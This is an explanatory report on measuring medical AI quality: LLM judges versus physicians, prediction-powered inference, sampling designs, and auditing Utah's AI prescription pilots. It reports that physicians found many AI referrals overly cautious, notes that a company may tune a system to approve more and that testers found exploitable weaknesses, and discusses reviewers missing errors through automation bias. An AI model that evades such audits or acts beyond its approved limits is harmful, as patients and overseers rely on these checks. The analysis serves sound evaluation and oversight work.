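Changing the judge can change every score even if the tested model stays the same. With the same rubric, on the diagnostic reasoning cases that Buckley and colleagues used, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answers an average of 74 percent, GPT-5 gave 59 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57 percent. Physicians also gave an average of 74 percent.

Suppose a hospital's old model scored 70 percent with Gemini as the judge, and its new model scores 60 percent with Claude. The new model may be about 7 points better despite scoring 10 points lower, because Claude scored the same answers 17 points lower than Gemini did. The hospital can't correct for this by adding 17 points to every score from Claude, because the gap between the two judges was only 6 points on the published cases.

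The safest way to change judges is to have the new one grade answers that experts have already rated, then compare its grades with theirs. A team that saved those answers and ratings can do this without paying the experts again. It will still need some new expert ratings once models start to write differently from those in the old sample.

A provider can also block a judge without retiring it. Afrasyab wanted GPT-5.5 to grade the models' answers to the complete HealthBench conversations, but OpenAI's content filter rejected every request. GPT-4.1 Mini graded them instead, so those scores and the scores for the shortened messages came from different judges. Such filters are most likely to interfere with evaluations of dangerous topics.

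### The case for a consistent judge

Experts are inconsistent too, and an LLM judge can apply one standard to every model. In the Rwandan study, LLM judges nearly reproduced their earlier scores when they scored the same answers again, with an average kappa of 0.90. Pairs of different LLM judges had an average kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.32 for pairs of doctors, even after the doctors had discussed their larger disagreements. But the doctors agreed slightly better as a group when measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0.55 versus 0.50), because some LLM judges were much stricter than others.

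The doctors gave higher scores to answers written by other clinicians, and this preference was stronger than any LLM judge's preference for its own model family. This may have been bias, but the clinicians' answers may also have suited Rwandan patients better.

Consistency is most useful for comparing models. An LLM judge that takes half a point off every answer leaves the ranking unchanged, but if two doctors rate different models, the stricter doctor's model can look worse. LLM judges are also much cheaper than doctors. Claude, the most expensive LLM judge used in Rwanda, cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a doctor.

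If a fixed LLM judge scores long answers or answers in its own style too highly, it will favor the same models each time, and repeating the evaluation won't reveal the error. A varied panel of doctors is less likely to err in the same direction on every answer.

Williams and colleagues point out that an LLM judge may disagree with doctors because the judge is right, and that clinical guidelines don't always settle who is right. When a judge and an expert disagree about whether a reply is dangerous, another expert has to read the reply.

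## Sampling designs that need fewer expert ratings

A team can have an LLM judge score every answer and experts rate a random sample, then use the sample to measure and correct the error in the judge's average. With a judge of ordinary quality, this method needs about half as many expert ratings as using experts alone to reach the same precision.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023 for research with few real measurements and many machine predictions. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that its formula for an average matches one that survey researchers already used.

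Suppose a model has answered 5,000 questions, and experts mark a random 200 of the answers as pass or fail. The experts pass 81 percent of the 200. The judge passes 84 percent of the same 200 and 82 percent of the other 4,800. The judge's pass rate on the 200 is 3 points higher than the experts', so the team subtracts 3 from 82 and gets an estimated pass rate of 79 percent.

The same sum has a second reading. By the judge's scores, the 200 answers were slightly better than the rest, so the experts' 81 percent should come down by 2 points. Taking off the full 2 points makes sense only if the judge is accurate, because a poor judge's 84 and 82 may differ by chance. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, written here as L:

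estimate = expert mean on n answers + L × (judge mean on the N other answers − judge mean on the n answers)

An L of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and an L of 1 gives the original method. With L at 0.7, the estimate in the example is 81 + 0.7 × (82 − 84) = 79.6 percent. The estimate is right on average for any L fixed in advance, because both judge means come from answers drawn at random from the same pool, so the difference between them averages zero.

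### How much the correction saves

The best L depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the experts'. Let s² be the variance of the experts' scores, t² the variance of the judge's scores, and c the correlation between the two. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = s²/n − 2Lcst/n + L²t²(1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance of the experts' mean alone. The last is the noise that the judge's two means add. The middle term is negative because the expert mean and the judge mean on the same n answers tend to be too high or too low together, and subtracting one cancels part of the other. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives the best weight:

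L = c × (s/t) × N/(n + N)

Putting this back into the first formula gives:

variance = (s²/n) × (1 − c²N/(n + N))

For a model that passes 80 percent of the time, s² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 200 expert ratings and no judge, the standard error is the square root of 0.16/200, or 2.8 percentage points. Adding a judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the experts' reduces it to 2.0 points when N is very large. Experts alone would need 200/0.51 = 392 ratings to reach the same standard error. At 15 minutes a rating and the Japanese rate of $72 an hour, the 192 extra ratings would take 48 hours and cost about $3,500.

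| Correlation between judge and experts | Standard error with 200 expert ratings | Ratings experts alone would need for this | Ratings needed to match 200 from experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 2.8 points | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 points | 267 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 points | 392 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 points | 1,053 | 38 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of ratings saved is roughly c². It also shows that, for pass-or-fail scores and large samples, no other unbiased way of combining the two sets of scores does better. To save more, a team needs a better judge or a better choice of answers for the experts to rate.

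A correlation of 0.7 is realistic, since the median in the review by Li, Li and colleagues was 0.69, but the correlation varies by criterion. If two criteria had correlations of 0.97 and 0.34, matching the kappas in the psychosis study, they would need about 94 and 12 percent fewer expert ratings, respectively. One random sample can serve every criterion, but it has to be large enough for the criterion with the lowest correlation.

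Unreliable expert ratings also limit the saving. If a single rater has reliability r, even a judge that gave every answer its true score would correlate with that rater at only √r, so the saving can't exceed r. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a pooled reliability of 0.27, which would limit the saving to at most about 27 percent.

The design also needs many more cases than the experts will rate. The 200 ratings in the example are worth 392 if there is a very large number of other answers, but only 329 if there are 800. Extra cases take little work if they are real questions that experts can score against a general rubric, but much more if each needs its own rubric. Adapting a case for Japan took four times as long as the 15 minutes assumed for a rating, so a team with that much work per case would do better to have experts rate more of the answers it already has.

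The same method can compare two models, using the differences between their scores instead of the scores themselves. Experts rate both models' answers to the same questions, and the gain in precision depends on how closely the judge's differences track the experts'. Suppose the experts' verdicts on two similar models differ on a quarter of 200 questions. The margin of error on the gap between the models would be about 7 points. A correlation of 0.7 between the judge's differences and the experts' would cut it to about 5. Chen and colleagues note that this correlation can differ a lot from the one for either model alone, so a team has to measure it separately.

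Halving the number of ratings shortens the turnaround by less than half, because the other steps take as long as before. The seven-week re-rating in the earlier example would take four and a half weeks. It would then finish before the next version's release in 21 of the 29 gaps between versions, up from 17.

### When the judge is no better than the model

A judge can agree with experts on nearly every answer and still save few expert ratings. For example, suppose a hypothetical judge passes 95 percent of good answers and fails 70 percent of bad ones. When 80 percent of a model's answers are good, this judge agrees with the experts on 90 percent of them, its correlation with their ratings is 0.68, and it saves 46 percent of the ratings. When 95 percent of the answers are good, agreement rises to 94 percent, but the correlation drops to 0.51 and the saving to 27 percent, because the judge now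 fails more good answers than bad ones. With L fixed at 1, using the judge in this case would be worse than ignoring it.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that c² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model passes. The judge can then reduce the number of expert ratings needed by at most half, however many answers it scores.

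For example, suppose 10 of 100 answers are bad and the judge makes 10 mistakes. Those mistakes lower the correlation least if the judge flags all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. Even then, half the flagged answers are good, the correlation is 0.67, and the saving is 44 percent.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Scores are pass or fail.
- Experts rate a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions.
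- The judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50 percent and no higher than the model's pass rate.

Dorner and colleagues extended the result to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, though only for the tuned method. They also worked out that a judge making half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could, at best, cut the number of expert ratings needed to a quarter.

They then measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. With pass-or-fail scores, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In most other cases on MMLU it was well below half.

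How far the limit applies to medical or legal answers depends on the task. Checking whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance is easier than writing a good reply, so a judge with a rubric can be more accurate than the model it grades, an exception that Dorner and colleagues note. Even then, the saving may not be large. If a model meets 60 percent of the criteria and a judge is right 85 percent of the time on both met and unmet ones, the judge reduces the number of expert ratings needed by only about 48 percent. The limit matters most in safety tests. If 97 percent of a model's replies are safe, the limit applies unless the judge agrees with the experts on more than 97 percent of all replies.

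### Small samples

Mani and colleagues point out that limits like Dorner's assume the best L is known exactly. In practice a team estimates L from the same few expert ratings, and the error in that estimate can cost more than the judge contributes. For normally distributed scores, the tuned method beats experts alone only if:

c > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation has to be above 0.24 with 20 ratings and above 0.07 with 200. A team with a few hundred ratings and a reasonable judge is unlikely to fail this condition.

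The margin of error is a bigger problem. If a team uses the same ratings to choose L and to calculate the margin, the margin is always narrower than it would be with expert ratings alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. When Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

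The remedy is to split the ratings in two, choose L on each half, apply it to the other half, and average the two results. This raises the required correlation for 20 ratings to 0.35. Replacing 200 ratings would therefore take somewhat more than the 38 given in the table.

### Choosing answers by the judge's verdict

So far the experts have rated answers picked purely at random. In stratified sampling, the team sorts the answers into groups, for example by topic, language or the judge's verdict. It then takes a random sample from each group and weights each group's result by the group's size.

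Sorting answers by the judge's verdict helps when bad answers are rare. Ideally, each group's share of the ratings should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the experts' scores within it. For the invented judge, 26 percent of the ratings should go to flagged answers. The table shows how many expert ratings would give the same precision as 200 without the judge, assuming a large pool of answers.

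| Design | 80% of answers good | 95% of answers good |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone, random sample | 200 | 200 |
| Random sample corrected with the judge | 108 | 147 |
| More ratings for flagged answers | 104 | 104 |

Rating extra flagged answers saves almost no ratings overall for the weaker model, because 18 percent of its answers are flagged and a random sample already contains plenty of them. For the stronger model, only 8 percent are flagged, and rating more of them cuts the total number of ratings by 29 percent. To divide the ratings this way, the team first needs a small pilot to estimate how often the judge is wrong on flagged and unflagged answers.

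Dorner and colleagues say that stratifying might relax their limit. In their tests on leading models, however, adding a judge to a stratified sample rarely cut the number of ratings needed by more than half.

### Sending experts the answers the judge finds hard

Active sampling goes further by giving each answer its own probability of being sent to an expert. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for machine-learning models whose test labels are expensive. Picking the most informative items skews the average, so the method reweights the results to correct for this.

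In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) combine ratings from a cheap judge and an expensive expert. They send each answer to the expert with a probability proportional to the size of the error they expect from the judge, and always send answers above a certain level of uncertainty. When the expert and the judge disagree, the team divides the difference between their ratings by the probability that the answer was sent to the expert.

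For example, suppose a judge wrongly passes ten similar answers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of expert review. An expert reviews one and fails it. The judge's score of 1 for that answer was too high by 1. Dividing this error by the 0.1 chance of review gives 10, so the answer counts as 1 − 10 = −9. The other nine still count as 1 each, so the total is zero, which is correct because all ten answers should have failed.

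The paper also gives a formula for how many answers experts should rate when everyone picks at random:

share rated by experts = √((judge's cost / expert's cost) × e / (s² − e))

Here e is the average squared difference between the judge's and the experts' scores. For pass-or-fail scores, this is the share of answers on which they disagree. In Croxford and colleagues' study, a physician's rating would cost about 240 times as much as a judge's. With the invented judge and the weaker model, e is 0.10 and s² is 0.16, so experts should rate one answer in twelve, and reaching a given precision would cost 31 percent less than with experts alone. But at that rate, 120 expert ratings would require 1,440 cases, more than most medical or legal evaluations have.

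Active sampling works better than random sampling only when the judge is much more reliable on some answers than on others and the team can tell which. The team can't tell at the start, because learning where the judge goes wrong takes expert ratings, a difficulty Angelopoulos and colleagues call a cold-start problem. The judge's own confidence is a poor substitute for those ratings if the judge is confident when it is wrong. The judges in the Rwandan study detected almost no demographic bias, so sampling the answers they were least confident about would have sent experts few of the biased ones.

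Every answer therefore needs some chance of review, so Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, include a little purely random selection in their design. They combine active selection with the judge correction, so experts tend to see answers for which the corrected score is still likely to be far off. This combination needed fewer labels than earlier methods in tests on images and tables of numbers, but the gain may not be the same for physicians rating free text.

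### Metric Match

Checking a judge against experts also requires expert ratings. Metric Match, a method by Unell and colleagues, reduces the number needed. It estimates the judge's reliability, not the quality of the model under test.

The team first has several other LLMs score all the answers and calculates how well the LLM judge agrees with them. It then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as it can afford to have experts rate, and calculates the same agreement within each one. Experts rate only the subset whose agreement is closest to the agreement across all the answers.

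Unell and colleagues tested this method on 15 datasets with four measures of agreement. Its reliability estimates had 18.7 percent less error on average than those from a random subset, and it needed 32.5 percent fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. It also outperformed stratified sampling and a bias correction. The same reduction in ratings would cut the earlier estimate of 50 physician-hours for checking a judge to about 34.

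The gain was smaller for deciding whether a judge's reliability is above a set threshold, a decision many teams care about. Metric Match did better than random selection in 65 percent of those comparisons.

The method does not guarantee estimates that are right on average. Unell and colleagues argue that this is acceptable when ratings are few, since an unbiased estimate from a tiny sample can be too imprecise to use. The tradeoff is a bad one if the other LLMs miss the same problems as the judge, because a subset that looks typical based on all their judgments may contain unusually few of the answers experts would object to.

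### Physicians review the 50 worst disagreements

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to decide where physicians should look for errors in the answer key of MedCalc-Bench. This benchmark tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. Its developers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts on which the answer key was based.

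The review had three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each of the 1,047 test answers five times, along with the facts and rules behind it. An answer counted as a likely error if at least four of the five checks found a clinically significant mistake.
2. The same model worked out each score afresh, again five times, without seeing the original answer. It could search the web, run calculations or reply that the notes lacked the necessary information. The team kept a new answer if at least four runs agreed.
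3. Three physicians worked out 50 of the scores on which the old and new answers differed most, without seeing either answer. One physician handled each case.

Ye and colleagues concluded that at least 27 percent of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. On the 50 cases, the physicians agreed with 74 percent of the new answers and 20 percent of the original ones. Errors in the original answers had made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

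Physicians reviewed less than 5 percent of the test cases, so this was an efficient way to find errors, but it can't measure how common they are. The 50 cases were the worst disagreements, so the 20 percent figure doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole. The 27 percent figure depends mainly on Gemini's work. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a note in the same way, their answers matched and no physician saw the case. Physicians could have covered this gap by also checking a random sample of matching answers.

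The new answers are better than the old key, but a team shouldn't treat them as expert answers. Even after five runs and a strict vote, only 74 percent of those in this difficult group agreed with the physician.

### Adaptive testing

School and licensing exams often use fewer questions by adapting to the candidate. To learn as much as possible about the candidate's ability from each question, a computer gives a harder one after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Under the usual statistical model, the information from a question is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the candidate's chance of getting it right. A question with a 50 percent chance is therefore about 25 times as informative as an equally well-designed one with a 99 percent chance.

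Adaptive testing suits AI benchmarks with answer keys because a script can mark each answer immediately and use the result to pick the next question. With expert judging, the test would have to pause after every answer until someone rated it. The designers also need to know how hard each question is, which they usually learn from the marked answers of many earlier candidates. For an expert-judged test, they would have to pay experts to rate dozens of models before adaptive testing saved any money.

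An LLM judge could mark the answers in an adaptive test so that the test doesn't have to wait for expert ratings. The judge's mistakes would then affect the choice of questions as well as the scores.

### Samples that aren't random

All the corrections depend on how the team chose the answers that experts rated. A common shortcut is to have experts review only the answers that the judge flags. For every 1,000 answers from the weaker model, the invented judge flags 180, of which 40 are good. Experts who reviewed all 180 would restore those 40, raising the measured pass rate from 82 to 86 percent. The team would have paid for 180 ratings and moved the estimate further from the true rate of 80 percent, because no expert would have reviewed the 60 bad answers that the judge passed.

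Cases can have unequal chances of being selected if the team knows those chances and weights the results accordingly. The team can't do this with a convenience sample, because the chances are unknown. Even with many ratings, the results may be biased because the first 50 cases in a file are easier than the rest or because busy raters skip the longest answers.

Even a properly random sample can miss rare errors. Suppose 1 percent of replies are dangerous and the judge misses 30 percent of those, or 3 in every 1,000 replies. A random sample of 200 replies has a 55 percent chance of containing none of the missed ones. The experts would then find no misses to correct for, and the margin of error would not reflect the undercount of dangerous replies.

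### Reusing an old correction on a new model

Reusing the previous model's correction avoids collecting new expert ratings, but it can make the new model's score less accurate even if the judge hasn't changed. In an invented example, a judge gives the weaker model 82 percent when the truth is 80, so the correction is −2 points. The same judge gives the stronger model 92 percent when the truth is 95. Subtracting 2 points lowers that score to 90 percent, which is further from the truth. Dorner and colleagues therefore advise estimating the judge's bias anew for each model.

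Another approach corrects for the judge's error rates instead of its average bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimate. In the simplest version, a judge that passes 95 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones gives:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30)

For the stronger model, this gives (0.9175 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 95 percent, which is right. But the formula works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and a better model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the judge now passed 60 percent of the bad answers, the formula would give 97 percent, making bad answers seem about half as common as they are. *BenGER* showed that a judge's accuracy can also depend on who wrote the answer.

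A team can safely reuse the previous model's value of L and the plan for dividing ratings between flagged and unflagged answers. Any L fixed in advance gives an estimate that is right on average, and an outdated L only makes the estimate less precise. The team still needs fresh expert ratings of the new model's answers, about 100 in the main example instead of 200.

Those ratings should come from the same experts where possible. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions rated by people, notes that adding newer models gets harder as the organisers lose access to the original raters, and that another group would give different scores. A new panel can first rate some of the old answers to show how its standard differs from the original panel's, but those extra ratings reduce the saving.

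## Expert auditing after deployment

A company can also release a product with tight limits and have experts review its decisions about real users. The company or a regulator then loosens the limits if the experts find few problems, or tightens them or withdraws the product if the problems are serious. Expert review no longer delays the release, but users may suffer from errors that a longer test would have caught.

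Utah is trying expert auditing after deployment with AI systems that prescribe drugs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

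### Three stages of review

In October 2026, Utah approved a system from the company Nolla Health that diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels for it. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

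The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages for pilots like Nolla's somewhat differently. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. To move on, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant. The last stage is a monthly sample of at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

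Utah's first pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and the system went live in January. The office set numerical targets for a later pilot, which covers psychiatric drugs.

| Pilot | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
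|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients, physician approves before issue | Next 1,000 patients, physician reviews every decision afterwards | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |
| Psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests, over 98 percent agreement needed | Next 1,000 requests, over 99 percent agreement needed | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions (Bruce's account) | First 100 patients, physician approves before issue | Up to the 500th patient, physician reviews decisions afterwards | Weekly sample |

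Doctronic's agreement lists measures such as the rate at which physicians agree with the system, but its description of the three stages doesn't set a minimum rate. Without one, the state has to decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them.

The companies have a strong financial reason to want the later stages. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a review takes ten minutes and is paid at the Japanese rate of $72 an hour, it costs $12, more than two months' subscription. Reviewing only a tenth of prescriptions costs an average of $1.20 per prescription.

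### What a run of clean reviews shows

Suppose a share p of a system's decisions are wrong and reviewers check n decisions at random. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean reviews, the true error rate could still be 3 percent, and after 500 it could be 0.6 percent. Showing that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients takes 3,000 clean reviews.

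| Decisions reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error | Physician hours at ten minutes each | Cost at $72 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 17 | $1,200 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 42 | $3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 83 | $6,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 208 | $15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 500 | $36,000 |

If Nolla treated 10,000 patients, 500 reviews that found no errors would still be compatible with 60 wrong prescriptions. That many errors may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but would be alarming for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list.

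The bound also assumes that reviewers recognize every error. If they catch only 70 percent of errors, 500 reviews that find none give a bound of 0.86 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

A total of 250 reviews may also include very few for any one drug. If a drug accounts for 2 percent of renewals, about 5 of the first 250 reviews will involve it. Five reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45 percent (the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers). The state has since changed Doctronic's agreement so that each group of medications moves to the second stage only after 250 prescriptions within that group. Ten groups would require 2,500 reviews and about 417 physician-hours.

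The new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. Many patients come back for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. If the system misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, all of that patient's prescriptions could be wrong together, so the true bound is looser than 3/n.

When reviewers check only a sample of decisions, several errors can occur before they see one. If they check 10 percent at random, each error has a one-in-ten chance of review, so the first error they see will be, on average, the tenth to occur. At 5 percent, it will be the twentieth on average. These averages are the same for common and rare errors, but reviewers take longer to find a rare one.

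### Doctronic's first five months

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave its first update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analyzed cases where physicians disagreed with its system and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit on purpose, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

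Results for the first five months followed in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the rest. They found 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious.

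A second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all reviewed cases. The second physician therefore judged about two-thirds of the disputed renewals appropriate.

The 97 percent figure is generous because the second look could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also checked some of the renewals that the first approved, they might have objected to a few. Having two physicians independently review a random sample would have given a fairer comparison. Neither figure would meet the 98 percent target for psychiatric renewals, although the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

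The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. This result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires physicians to review the decisions for all 1,000 patients. If the reviews found no errors, 100 of them would give an upper bound of 3 percent on the error rate, and 1,000 would give 0.3 percent.

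The pilot of Doctronic's system was still in its first stage after seven months. OpenAI released four new numbered versions between January and the end of July. Auditing after deployment let patients use the system sooner, but it hadn't yet produced enough evidence to loosen supervision.

### What reviewing physicians can miss

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic's agreement with the state only after the state had made it. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason during the first stage of the pilot, but it doesn't apply to the later stages.

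The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to work independently. It warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes studies in which clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations even when they could have detected the error. If the Utah reviewers did the same, the 91 percent figure is too high.

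Companies could test for this cheaply by having physicians decide some cases before seeing the system's recommendation, or by adding invented cases with known errors to the review queue. If reviewers missed 10 of 50 planted errors, the company could estimate that they were also missing about 20% of real ones.

Physicians also can't catch an error when the necessary facts are missing. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the system and the physician could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. It notes that clinicians elsewhere also renew prescriptions with incomplete information. That comparison is fair, but an auditor still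 can't see the missing facts. The state later listed better health-record requirements among its improvements to the pilot.

A physician who reviews a renewal on the day can't see a side effect that starts three weeks later. The state relies on patients, pharmacists and the company to report such harms. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The rule is sensible if someone connects the event to the prescription, but a patient who stops using a cream because it burns may never tell anyone.

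### When the model underneath changes

The rule of three applies only to the system that produced the reviewed decisions. If a company replaces the underlying model after 500 clean reviews, those reviews do not bound the new system's error rate and, strictly speaking, the count should restart at zero.

Doctronic's agreement counts patients "processed through the system", and its description of the stages doesn't mention restarting after a model change. The company's proposal describes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can also "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many referrals too cautious. A system tuned to be less cautious might make more dangerous mistakes, and the reviews of the more cautious version wouldn't include them.

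Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that a vendor may be able to make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first faced, according to TechTarget's summary.

Restarting the full count of 3,000 reviews for every new version is hard at the current pace of releases. Ten physicians each reviewing for five hours a week would need ten weeks, longer than the median gap of 55 days between a company's model versions. At a 10 percent sampling rate, the product would also need 30,000 prescriptions in that time. A smaller count is more practical, since repeating 500 reviews takes 83 hours, about the same as the 73 hours estimated earlier for rating a new model's answers before release.

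A company could save time by running the old cases through the new model. If the model made the same decision in 470 of 500 cases, physicians would need to review only the 30 that changed, which would take five hours. This works for prescriptions because a decision to renew 20 milligrams of a drug can be exactly the same as before, while two free-text answers are almost never identical.

Replaying saved conversations is only a partial check, because a new model may ask different questions and a saved conversation can't show how the patient would have answered them. Physicians should therefore approve the new model's first prescriptions before they go out, even if the replay finds no problems.

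### Other records of real use

Most AI products have no arrangement like Utah's, and the available records differ in what they can show.

A hospital can see what its clinicians type into its AI system. The New York study by Vishwanath and colleagues drew its 100 clinical questions from such records, so it missed anything clinicians asked on their own phones. Physicians rated new answers to those questions rather than the answers the clinicians had originally received, and the ratings can't show whether a bad answer changed a patient's treatment.

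Researchers can measure the effect on care more directly by having physicians review whole visits. In Kenya, the clinic network Penda Health and OpenAI introduced a system that checked clinicians' decisions in the background. Handler reports that it reduced diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients. Error rates were calculated per clinic visit, and physicians could find only the errors that were evident from the visit records.

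OpenAI's estimates cover the largest number of users. In October 2025, the company estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

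The company also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 percent of ratings. These reviews compare models on difficult conversations and don't measure the share of all users who received a bad answer.

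Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimates because only OpenAI can see the full records behind them. The estimates also depend on software that finds the relevant conversations, and it is likely to miss people who hide their distress. OpenAI usually can't see what someone did after closing the chat.

In law, anyone can see the AI failures that reach a court's attention. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, often a citation to a nonexistent case. The database had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

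This database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI. A rising count could mean that the tools are getting worse, that more people use them, or that judges check more citations. Many entries don't identify the tool, let alone its version. Invented cases are also among the easier errors to catch. Magesh and colleagues found that legal tools often misstated real cases, and a court may overlook those errors. Bad advice that never leads to a filing doesn't appear in the database.

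Utah's pilots have better data than any court database because companies must report each month how many renewals their systems accepted and denied, and how many a physician reviewed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also allows Nolla to share de-identified data with outside auditors and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

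### What regulators ask for

The FDA has a partial solution to the problem of changing models. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. If the agency approves, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

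This suits a company that retrains its own image-reading software on more scans. It is harder for a company that builds on a general-purpose model, because the company may not know in advance how OpenAI or Google will change that model. The protocol also needs a test that each new version must pass. If the product gives free-text advice, experts may have to rate the answers again for each version.

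In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and how to detect when it declines, but set no new requirements. According to Handler, the agency also signaled looser oversight of some software that supports clinical decisions, which leaves more responsibility with developers and hospitals. Many products clinicians use therefore depend on voluntary checks. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that there is no framework for continually evaluating general and medical AI tools against each other.

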